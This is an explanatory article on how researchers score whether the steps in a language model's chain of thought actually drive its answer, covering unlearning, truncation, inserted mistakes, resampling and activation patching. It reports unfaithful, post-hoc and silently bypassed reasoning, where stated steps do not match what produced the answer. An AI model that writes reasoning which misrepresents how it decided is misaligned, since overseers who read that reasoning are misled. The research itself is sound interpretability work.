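# Evaluating whether reasoning steps support the final answer of a language model

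## What it means for a step to support an answer

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" usually makes a model write several sentences of reasoning first, which tends to help on problems that take more than one inference. People also read this reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer. But the reasoning can be fluent, and even correct, without describing anything that happened inside the model, so researchers have looked for ways to score what each part of it contributed to the answer.

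### Steps, answers and probabilities

A step is one unit of a reasoning chain, and studies divide chains into steps differently. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) splits chains into sentences and keeps those with at least two content words, such as nouns, verbs or numbers. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats each block of text between blank lines as a step. A block can contain both a premise and a conclusion, and a single score for the block will not show which of them mattered.

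Much of this research uses multiple-choice questions because their answers are easy to score. One such question, from *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026), will serve as an example throughout. It asks which object best illustrates the refraction of light: (A) eyeglasses, (B) mirrors, (C) a silver bowl or (D) television sets. A model from the LLaMA-3 family wrote three steps. Step 1 is "Refract means to bend light." Step 2 is "Which object bends light?" In Step 3, the model concludes that eyeglasses (A) are "a great example of an object that refracts light."

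The model's predicted answer was eyeglasses. "Predicted" means only that the model gave this answer; here it also happens to be correct. The direct answer is the one a model gives when told to answer without writing any reasoning. To get either one, Tutek and colleagues end the prompt with an opening bracket, so that the natural next token is an option letter. They read off the probability of each letter and rescale so that the options sum to 1:

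p(A) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)]

where P is the raw probability of the letter. Because of the rescaling, whatever eyeglasses loses some other option must gain, so a step can help the predicted answer simply by hurting a rival. The probability can also fall a long way, say from 0.95 to 0.55, without any change in which option comes top.

A step's contribution is the amount by which it changes the probability of the predicted answer:

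contribution = p(predicted answer, step in place) − p(predicted answer, step altered)

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "altered" means. A researcher can delete the sentence, falsify it, or try to remove its content from the model's weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine its behaviour). There is no reason to expect these interventions to give the same contribution, so a reported contribution means little unless the researcher states which one they used.

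How well models do without a chain of thought also matters. In tests by Tutek and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 70% of questions in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, when it answered directly, and 78% with a chain of thought. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, did slightly worse with a chain on another science set, ARC-Challenge, scoring 87% with it and 91% without. So for many of these questions, the model can reach the answer without the written reasoning.

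### Three questions inside one word

Someone who asks whether step 1 supports "eyeglasses" might be asking whether the step is a good reason for that answer. They might instead be asking whether the answer depends on the sentence being in the text, or on matching information stored in the model's weights, namely what "refract" means.

A reader can tell whether a step is a good reason without running the model. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) treat the validity of a reasoning trace and its faithfulness as separate targets. A survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), further divides the quality of a step into coherence, which requires that earlier steps supply what the step needs, and utility, which is whether the step helps towards the correct answer. For example, "add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing before it explains where the 42 came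 from. The survey describes coherence as partly subjective, since annotators of one dataset marked even the trivial statement that a part of something is present in that thing as necessary.

Support here concerns the answer the model predicted, so it differs slightly from utility. If the model had chosen mirrors and written that mirrors bend light, the sentence would have been false but would still have supported the model's answer.

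By these standards, step 1 is a good but incomplete reason, and step 2 asserts nothing. Step 3 is harder to judge. If it is true, the answer follows immediately, so a reader asked how well it supports the answer would probably rate it highly. But it also restates the answer, so a reader looking for grounds could fairly object that it offers none. Mitsuhashi and colleagues take it to contain the key knowledge.

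To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning text, a researcher can keep the weights fixed, change a sentence, and have the model answer again. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues propose a more demanding version, in which an assertion is irrelevant and should not count as part of the justification if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. Testing whether the answer depends on stored knowledge requires changing the weights instead.

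Deleting a step's text and removing its content from the model's weights can have very different effects, as some invented probabilities for step 1 show. Suppose the model gives eyeglasses a probability of 0.96 with all three steps present and 0.95 after a researcher deletes step 1. Suppose also that the model gives eyeglasses 0.80 when it answers directly, but only 0.40, less than it gives mirrors, after training removes the definition from its weights. Step 1 is then a good reason whose text adds only 0.01 to the probability of eyeglasses, while its content, as stored in the weights, adds 0.40.

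When Mitsuhashi and colleagues made the model unlearn step 3, its answer changed. The answer also changed when they made it unlearn an unrelated sentence about things taking decades to decompose. The second result weakens the evidence that the answer depends on stored knowledge of step 3, because disturbing the weights may be enough to change this answer, whatever content is removed.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

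The distinction between a convincing explanation and an accurate one is older than chains of thought. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Either can occur without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model decided. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

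Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's process, because if they understood the process they would not need the explanation. Showing that people do better work with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

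A support rating is a reader's judgement of how well a step backs the predicted answer, so it measures plausibility. It is a good measure of whether a step reads as a reason, but it can't show that the model used the step. If a contribution score differs from the rating, that alone doesn't make the score wrong.

Barez and colleagues call a chain faithful only if it is procedurally correct and accurately reflects the decision process. Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower sense seems more useful for scoring steps, because it allows a bad argument to be a faithful report of a bad process, which an auditor would want to find. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for degrees of faithfulness instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Any explanation approximates the process and so loses information, and a strict test will eventually find a case where the explanation and the process differ.

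### The text in front of the model and the knowledge in its weights

Tests that edit the reasoning text measure contextual faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the reasoning in the model's context. Tutek and colleagues' main objection to these tests is that deleting a step from the text does not remove the knowledge from the model. If a researcher deletes "Refract means to bend light" from the chain, the model can recover the definition from its weights (the model's parameters) and answer as before. Tutek and colleagues want to measure parametric faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on knowledge in the weights that matches the written reasoning. Their method, FUR, makes the model unlearn one step at a time and checks whether the direct answer changes.

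The test uses the direct answer because a chain written after the unlearning would also be different, and nobody could then tell whether the new text or the missing knowledge had changed the answer. It covers only cases where the direct answer and the answer after a chain agree, and it assumes that the internal reasoning is the same in those cases too. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the model could reach the same option through different reasoning.

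Tutek and colleagues hold that parametric faithfulness gives a stronger guarantee than contextual faithfulness. But in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that it covers only the knowledge a chain puts into words, and misses anything that shaped the chain without appearing in it. For example, if the LLaMA model tended to choose the first option, unlearning facts about light would be unlikely to reveal this. Contextual tests check only whether the answer and the text are consistent, and don't examine the model's internals.

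*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) draws a related distinction between an explanation that reflects how the model decides and a reasoning trace on which the prediction causally depends. The prediction can depend only on text written before the answer, but an explanation written afterwards can still be accurate. A chain the model did not need can also be accurate. If the model's direct answer is already eyeglasses, the three steps may be "post-hoc", meaning that the answer would have been the same without them, but they may still express the knowledge that produced it.

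### Necessity, sufficiency and overdetermination

A step is necessary if the answer fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the answer when other support is missing. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measure both as differences in the probability of the predicted answer. For necessity, they keep the earlier steps intact and compare the probability when the step is as written with the probability when it is altered. For sufficiency, they make the same comparison after altering all the earlier steps. In their mathematics problems, they alter steps by making small changes to numbers. The refraction question has no numbers, so the table below shows the effects of deleting step 3 or making step 1 false, using invented probabilities throughout.

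| Earlier steps | p(eyeglasses) with step 3 | p(eyeglasses) without step 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.03 (necessity) |
| Step 1 changed to "Refract means to bounce light back" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 (sufficiency) |

In the top row, step 3 seems to have little effect on the answer. In the bottom row, where the false definition shifts the model towards mirrors, step 3 is almost enough by itself to restore the answer. Zhao and colleagues average the sizes of the two differences, which gives about 0.32 here, reasoning that a step can matter by being necessary, sufficient or both.

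Yu and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency differently, following Judea Pearl's causal theory. Their probability of necessity is the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong when a corrupted version replaces a step and the model rewrites the steps after it. Because the model can correct the error as it rewrites, a step can be unnecessary by this definition even if it is necessary when the later text stays fixed. They assess sufficiency for the whole chain, by whether it yields the correct answer.

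The top row of the table is a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing one rock at a time would identify neither as a cause. In the related case of preemption, one cause produces the effect before a backup cause can. Mueller recommends adding absent causes as well as removing present ones, which is roughly what the bottom row does.

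Mueller reports that backup components are well documented inside networks, but that nobody had yet shown truly simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Usually the effects add up, so each cause has some measurable effect. This is a good argument for graded scores over yes-or-no ones.

Redundancy between the text and the weights is much easier to find. Wherever the direct answer matches the predicted one, the model could do without the text. Multiple-choice questions are also prone to this redundancy. Nwadike and colleagues cite one about where Sammy should go to find people, in which the link between "people" and the option "populated areas" may be enough to pick the answer without intermediate steps. A similar link between eyeglasses, lenses and bent light might be enough to answer the refraction question. The weights may also contain several routes to the same answer. Mitsuhashi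 and colleagues suggest that larger models have more "detour reasoning paths", but leave that hypothesis for others to verify.

A contribution near zero is therefore ambiguous. The step may have had no effect on the answer, or it may have been one of several supports that were each sufficient. The sufficiency test can sometimes tell these apart. In one case, Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct self-check in place, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check. Overdetermination can't explain this result, because the check had no effect even after the other support was removed.

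### Why there is no answer key

Researchers have no record of the model's true reasons to compare all these scores with. They can read every weight and intermediate value in an open model, but they don't have a way to translate those numbers into reasons. Tutek and colleagues say that nobody can label the ground truth for faithfulness, because the model's internal process is unknown.

A model's computation may not translate perfectly into a few sentences. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a chain of thought as a lossy compression of a computation spread across the network, and they warn against treating its omissions as proof that what it does say is false. In a case that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found features that act like a lookup table for "something near 36 plus something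 near 60" working alongside others that carry out the addition. No ordered list of sentences matches that process very well. Asking the model for its reasons only produces more text, and whether that text reflects the computation is also uncertain.

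## Editing the written reasoning

Tests of contextual faithfulness change the written reasoning but not the model's weights. They need no extra training, which is probably one reason so many studies use them.

### Four ways to edit a chain

Most of the tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues tried four edits to the written reasoning of an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, from primary-school science to algebra word problems, and sampled 100 chains of reasoning for each question, typically about four sentences long. After each chain, they asked for the most likely answer and recorded the probability of each option.

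The simplest edit is truncation. Lanham and colleagues cut the chain after each sentence in turn, starting with no sentences, and have the model answer from what remains. The refraction chain would give four versions, with zero, one, two and three steps. If the model chose eyeglasses every time, the researchers would call the reasoning post-hoc.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (Lanham et al., 2023) also tests the effect of inserting a mistake. A second model writes a wrong version of one sentence, which replaces the original. Everything after that sentence is discarded, and the tested model writes the rest of the chain before answering. The paper estimates that at least 80% of the replacement sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth of the edits may have been too weak to show whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

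In one question, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. A mistake was then inserted into its reasoning, changing 24% to 20%. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Because its answer changed, the chain counted as used under the test.

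The model's result of 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than to the option it chose, although Lanham and colleagues give this as a case of the model choosing the closest option. Multiple-choice options can hide the effect of a mistake. If the model had chosen the closest option here, it would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have recorded no effect even though the model had followed the mistake through the rest of its reasoning.

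Paraphrasing tests whether the wording of a chain carries information that human readers can't see, for example in its punctuation or choice of synonyms. A model that has not seen the question rewords only the first part of the chain, because the last sentence usually states the answer, and the tested model continues from there. On almost every task, accuracy hardly changed, so the exact phrasing probably isn't what makes chains useful.

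The fourth edit replaces the whole chain with filler, a string of dots up to the length of the longest chain sampled for that question. This tests whether a chain helps only because a longer text gives the model more computation before it answers. The dots did not improve accuracy, and on some tasks they slightly reduced it.

Paraphrase and filler tests help explain why reasoning chains improve accuracy, but they evaluate the chain as a whole. Truncating the chain and inserting mistakes are more useful for scoring individual steps.

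### How much the answers depended on the text

For each task, Lanham and colleagues plot how often the model gives the same answer with a shortened chain as with the full one, against the share of the chain it saw. They summarise the task by the area above this curve. An area of zero means truncation never changed the answer, and a larger area means the answer depended more on the text. They calculate a similar area for inserted mistakes.

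| Question set | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
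| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the three science sets and more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems. The refraction question resembles the science questions, so deleting one of its steps would probably have little effect on the answer.

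A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning even when the reasoning improves accuracy little or not at all, because a chain can lead to a wrong answer as well as a right one. A chain raised accuracy on LogiQA by only about one percentage point, yet LogiQA has the second-largest area. On HellaSwag, the chain lowered accuracy, but answers still depended on the text more than they did for several datasets where chains helped.

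Inserted mistakes had more effect than truncation on every task, probably because a mistake pushes the model towards another answer, whereas truncation only removes support. Tutek and colleagues compare FUR against the mistake test.

Neither test isolates a single step very well. Cutting the refraction chain after step 1, for example, removes both step 2 and step 3. A researcher can roughly score one step by comparing a cut just before it with a cut just after it, which amounts to tracking the answer's probability after every step.

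Lanham and colleagues caution that a post-hoc chain can still be faithful, and that a chain that changes the answer can be unfaithful in other ways. They also could not say how much weight each test deserved, because they had no other way to observe the model's reasoning.

### Whether the scores measure accuracy

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that needs less compute, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain. Answering without a chain is equivalent to truncating all of it. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. The researchers concluded that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

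Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models and found a problem at the small end. A model that is too weak to answer may simply favour one letter. It then gives the same letter with or without a chain, and the measure counts this as unfaithful reasoning. To correct for the habit, they shuffled the options, recorded how often the model's direct answer kept the same letter, and divided by that share:

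normalised score = share of answers that match with and without a chain / share of direct answers that keep their letter after shuffling

A high score is meant to indicate unfaithfulness. The corrected score rose steadily with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation across models and tasks, compared with only 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues object that more accurate models would score as less faithful almost automatically under such a measure, and they advise against using it to assess faithfulness.

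Their objection is sound, but the correction probably produces some of the correlation. If a model always answers four-option questions correctly, shuffling the options leaves its answer under the same letter about a quarter of the time, so it scores 1/0.25 = 4. A model that always chooses A scores 1/1 = 1. The accurate model scores four times as high, even though neither model used its chain.

With or without the correction, the underlying difficulty is that a model that can answer directly has little need of its chain. In the figures from Lanham and colleagues, the truncation areas mostly shrink as accuracy without a chain rises. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may hold the content of the steps in their weights. They propose altering that knowledge and observing the answer, which is essentially what FUR does.

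### Testing a step in two contexts

The True Thinking Score of Zhao and colleagues tries to deal with redundancy inside the text. It averages the size of a step's necessity, with the earlier steps intact, and of its sufficiency, with those steps disturbed:

TTS(s) = ½ ( |p(y | C, s) − p(y | C, s′)| + |p(y | C′, s) − p(y | C′, s′)| )

Here y is the predicted answer, s is the step, C is the text before it, and s′ and C′ are altered versions of s and C. To obtain each probability, the researchers cut the chain immediately after the step, add "The final result is", and read off the model's confidence in y. They alter a step by adding a random nonzero integer from −3 to 3 to the numbers in it, or delete the step if it has no numbers. In the earlier steps they change only numbers.

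The two tests can disagree in either direction. In the refraction example, step 3 was almost unnecessary but nearly sufficient. For the opposite case, suppose a chain about a shop has the steps "The boxes hold 48 pens" and then "The shop gives away 9", and the model predicts that 39 pens remain. The second step might score as follows, using invented probabilities.

| Earlier step | p(39) if the shop gives away 9 | p(39) if the shop gives away 10 | Difference |
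|---|---|---|---|
| "The boxes hold 48 pens" | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.60 (necessity) |
| "The boxes hold 50 pens" | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 (sufficiency) |

The model needs the fact that the shop gave away 9 pens, but this fact won't lead it to 39 if it starts from 50. The score is (0.60 + 0.03)/2, or about 0.32, the same as for step 3 of the refraction chain. So an essential step that is weak by itself can get the same score as a dispensable step that is strong by itself. Zhao and colleagues found that the two differences often diverge in real chains, and a study that reports only the average loses this information.

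The score also ignores direction, so a step that pushes the model away from its predicted answer can score as highly as one that pushes towards it. Zhao and colleagues chose this because they wanted to measure how much the model uses a step, regardless of whether it helps or harms. Anyone measuring support would need to keep the plus and minus signs.

Most steps score close to zero. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, steps from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. In a later revision of the paper, Zhao and colleagues tested larger models on another set of competition problems. They call steps that scored 0.005 or less "decorative". Nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 (around a trillion parameters) and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B.

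The scores carry information about which steps the answer depends on. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from its chains, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps first.

Even so, "decorative" may be too strong a word for some low-scoring steps. In one example, a smaller Nemotron model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than a hundred-billionth in both tests. But the chain had already stated "cot x" before the check. Disturbing the earlier steps should weaken their support for the answer, but the procedure changes only numbers, and "cot x" contains none, so the model could probably still copy the answer. The near-zero score shows that the check was redundant in that text, but not that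 it could never have affected the answer.

Zhao and colleagues describe the score as an approximate probe that works best for mathematics. For common-sense questions, where steps rarely contain numbers, they had GPT-5 write subtly false versions of the steps. Most steps again scored low.

### When the model repairs or ignores the edit

An edited step can affect the answer only if the model follows it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) give the example of a reasoning chain that contains "She buys 3 more apples" and reaches a total of 8. They change the 3 to a 7 and the total to 12, cut the chain there, and have the model continue. The model might use 12 and get the answer wrong, which they call error propagation. It might write that the problem gives 3, not 7, which is self-correction. Or it might continue with 8 apples without mentioning the false step, which is silent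 bypass.

They ran this test on the model Gemma-2-9B-IT, using only questions it had first answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered steps a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each chain. Some edits changed a number or an operation, and others asserted a wrong answer or contradicted a premise. They sorted the 21,238 continuations using a set of rules and an LLM judge.

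| Question set | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Task difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of edit. Changing numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics but 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Within MMLU, where all questions have the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern at higher rates. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed the errors much less often, 17% of the time even on BIG-Bench Hard.

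The position of a step also matters, but its effect seems to depend on the test. Jia and Mu found that early errors spread to the answer more often than late ones, in 33.5% of cases against 22.5%. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with later steps scoring higher on average. Their procedures may explain the difference. Jia and Mu let the model continue writing, so an early error has more text to spread through. Zhao and colleagues demand an answer immediately after the step, and after an early step the model is often not yet close to one. Scores from the two designs therefore shouldn't be ranked together.

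The boundary between self-correction and silent bypass was much less stable than the error rate. Jia and Mu had the judge relabel the continuations that had not propagated the error, using four versions of its instructions. The share it called bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The original instructions were to count a continuation as self-correction if the model used the right number, even if it never mentioned the mistake.

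Two human annotators then labelled 500 continuations independently, without seeing the earlier labels, and agreed on 97.4% of them. Of 119 continuations that the original labels called self-corrections, they read 86 as silent bypass. They changed only 13 from silent bypass to self-correction. Jia and Mu had deliberately included many disputed cases, so these proportions don't apply to the whole dataset, but the self-correction figures in the table are almost certainly too high. This matters because an explicit correction, unlike a bypass, is evidence that the altered sentence affected what the model wrote next.

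The annotators also found errors in the scoring of answers. Of 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations in one part of the sample that were originally labeled as error propagation, 14 had reached the right answer. In most of these cases, the software had mistaken a stray letter "A" for the model's choice. In a small random sample, people found error propagation in 6 of 25 BIG-Bench Hard continuations, compared with 11 under the original labels. The rate was still higher than on the easier sets, but the true gap is probably smaller than the table shows.

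In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) treat silent repair as a failure of faithfulness in its own right. For each of 7,186 problems in seven areas, they had OpenAI's o3 write a flawed argument for a specific wrong answer. They placed this argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested twelve open models and left closed ones out of the main results because many have safeguards that make their reasoning hard to edit.

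Han and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions. The first, stance consistency, requires the reasoning, any explanation and the answer to support the same option, unless the model identifies what was wrong with the earlier text when it switches options. The second, causal influence, requires the flawed argument to change the option supported by either the model's subsequent reasoning or its answer. They count a response as faithful only if the model is consistent both with and without the flawed argument, and the argument has some influence. They use only cases where the argument opposes the model's original view, since otherwise an unchanged answer would be uninformative.

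By this definition, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The most common failure came after the researchers had inserted the argument, when models wrote or accepted one line of reasoning and then gave an answer that didn't follow from it. Results were faithful 24% of the time in code, 28% in mathematics and 70% in legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that silent corrections are more likely in mathematics because a model has to fix an error to reach an acceptable answer, while a legal argument can reasonably go in several directions.

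Training also seems to affect the score. Adding reinforcement learning to a version of MiMo-7B that had learned from worked examples reduced its score from 60% to 46%, and the same change reduced Olmo-3-7B's score from 61% to 51%. Han and colleagues attribute the drops to reinforcement learning rewarding correct answers and tidy formatting, but not consistency between the reasoning and the answer.

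The figure of 49.7% is not a rate of silent repair, because a model can fail the second condition, read literally, by openly rejecting the flawed argument, explaining why, and returning to its original reasoning and answer. Most people would call that good behaviour. The test also inserts a whole argument by another model, so it can't show how much any one of the tested model's own steps contributed.

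### Changing the words and changing the activations

A changed answer can also be ambiguous, because the answer might depend on the edited step or the model might be responding to a transcript that no longer makes sense. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with a second intervention that leaves the visible words unchanged.

The researchers used invented words and facts of the form "the r of X is Y", so the model could not know the answers from training. Each question requires two to six lookups, and the model writes down the result of each one. For every step, the researchers knew which final answer would follow if that step had named something else. They counted an intervention as successful only if the model switched to that answer, which is a stricter test than checking whether the answer changed at all.

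One version of the experiment replaced the word in the text. The other used activation patching, which meant running the model on an altered question where it wrote the other word, recording its activations (the intermediate values inside the network) at that point, and copying them into the original run.

For Qwen3-4B, text edits changed the answer to the expected one in 88.2% of cases and patching did so in 76.9%. Patching at random positions did so in about 11%. Among steps tested with both methods, 111 changed the answer only under text editing and 14 only under patching. The gap between the two methods was about 20 percentage points for questions with two lookups and 7 points for those with six.

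The smaller Qwen3-1.7B had lower rates, 67.6% for text edits and 54.8% for patching. Its patching rate also fell from 68% at two lookups to 30% at six, while the larger model's barely changed. The small model's written steps seem to matter less as the problem gets longer, the opposite of what Jia and Mu found when they compared easier and harder tasks.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating text-editing scores as upper bounds on how much a model's computation uses its stated steps. This caution seems reasonable, but patching can also miss effects. Patching the original fact in the question ought to change the answer nearly every time, yet in their tests it did so in only 83% of cases. Imperfect patching may therefore explain part of the gap between the two methods.

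Both methods still found a large effect. Most steps mattered on these invented facts, whereas Gemma followed fewer than 4% of the false steps in school mathematics. The studies also differ in other ways, including their models and edits, but a model is much less likely to bypass a step when its weights contain no knowledge it could use instead.

### What an unchanged answer shows

If the answer stays the same after a step is edited, the model could produce it without the original step. This helps when deciding whether to shorten a chain, or when judging whether a false statement in the text would mislead the model. It doesn't show that the model ignored the step, because the model may have corrected an error introduced by the edit or found the same information elsewhere.

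Sometimes the edit could not have changed the answer. In one of Jia and Mu's examples, the question is whether "not(True) and False" is true or false, and the altered step gives the value of not(True) as True. The model continues with the correct value and answers False. But anything "and" False is False, so a model that used the altered value would have given the same answer. Only the written continuation shows that the model didn't follow the error.

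An unchanged answer also does not show that the step is an inaccurate report. Jia and Mu point out that a model may solve an easy problem reliably inside the network and describe that solution correctly in its chain of thought. Editing the description would then not change the answer.

Some evidence suggests that this happens often enough to distort the scores. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared human labels for 633 chains from two open models with a score that averages the change in the answer's probability when each step is deleted in turn. The score was higher for a faithful chain than for an unfaithful one only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

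The reversal came mainly from questions the models got right. On those questions, chains the annotators considered faithful had an average score of 0.23, while those they considered post-hoc averaged about 0.41. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a model that has written a justification for an answer it could not otherwise reach may need all of the text. On questions the models got wrong, the score was no better than chance at telling faithful chains from post-hoc ones.

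These labels can't be treated as ground truth, because the annotators judged written chains and probably knew which answers were correct. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements of faithfulness therefore applies to them too. But the proposed explanation agrees with the results on easy and hard questions, and it suggests that researchers should check whether the model gives the same answer without writing a chain before they interpret a low score. If it does, they should expect a low score whether or not the chain is faithful. If it doesn't, the answer depends on something in the chain, and a low score for one step is a reason to test the others, alone and in combination.

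## Resampling the reasoning from each step

Editing a model's reasoning can change its answer just because the edited reasoning no longer makes sense. Resampling avoids this problem because the model generates the alternative reasoning itself.

The researcher cuts the chain just before a step and has the model continue from there to an answer many times. These continuations, called rollouts, differ because the model picks its words with some randomness. The researcher then collects a second set of rollouts from just after the step. If 60 out of 100 rollouts from before the step reach the predicted answer, and 80 out of 100 from after the step do, then writing the step raised the chance of that answer by about 0.2.

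On the refraction question, step 1 would probably score close to zero, because the model would choose eyeglasses nearly every time with or without the definition. Researchers who resample therefore tend to pick questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

An early version of the method worked on single tokens, the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 continue from likely alternatives at each token of a response. For one question about an actress, the most common answer among the continuations was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, where it suddenly switched to Mia Sara. Some of these forks came at punctuation marks. Such forks show how unstable the text is, but a punctuation mark is not a reasoning step, and later studies mostly resample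 from whole sentences or paragraphs.

### Three measures of a sentence's effect

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they kept one chain that reached the right answer and one that did not. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers drew 100 rollouts at each sentence. They ignored sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

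They compared three measures. Forced-answer importance interrupts the model before and after a sentence and makes it answer at once, much as the truncation test does. Resampling importance lets the model finish its reasoning first. Both compare the full spread of answers before and after the sentence, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log [P(a) / Q(a)], summed over every answer a

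For resampling importance, P(a) is the share of rollouts that reach answer a when the model continues from just before the sentence, and Q(a) is the share when it continues with the sentence in place. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

The third measure, counterfactual importance, excludes rollouts in which the model writes the same sentence again, because they don't show what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They calculate the cosine similarity between the original sentence and its replacement, and keep only the rollouts where it is below 0.8.

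One of their problems, which illustrates how the filter works, is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially works toward 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, without a zero in front, so the right answer is 19. Sentence 13 of the model's reasoning is a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually leads to 19. In the invented percentages below, half of the replacement sentences propose the same conversion.

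| Rollouts | Answer 19 | Answer 20 | Divergence from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sentence 13 in place | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| From before sentence 13, all | 60% | 40% | 0.10 |
| From before sentence 13, different replacements only | 40% | 60% | 0.38 |

Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered measure may overestimate sentences that the model tends to repeat, but it seems to underestimate them. A rollout that repeats the sentence has the same chance of each answer as one that started with it, so including such rollouts brings the two spreads of answers closer together.

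The 0.8 threshold is the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different, regardless of how many differ in meaning. Two calculations that differ by one digit would probably count as the same, although that digit might decide the answer. The filter can also leave very few rollouts, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain.

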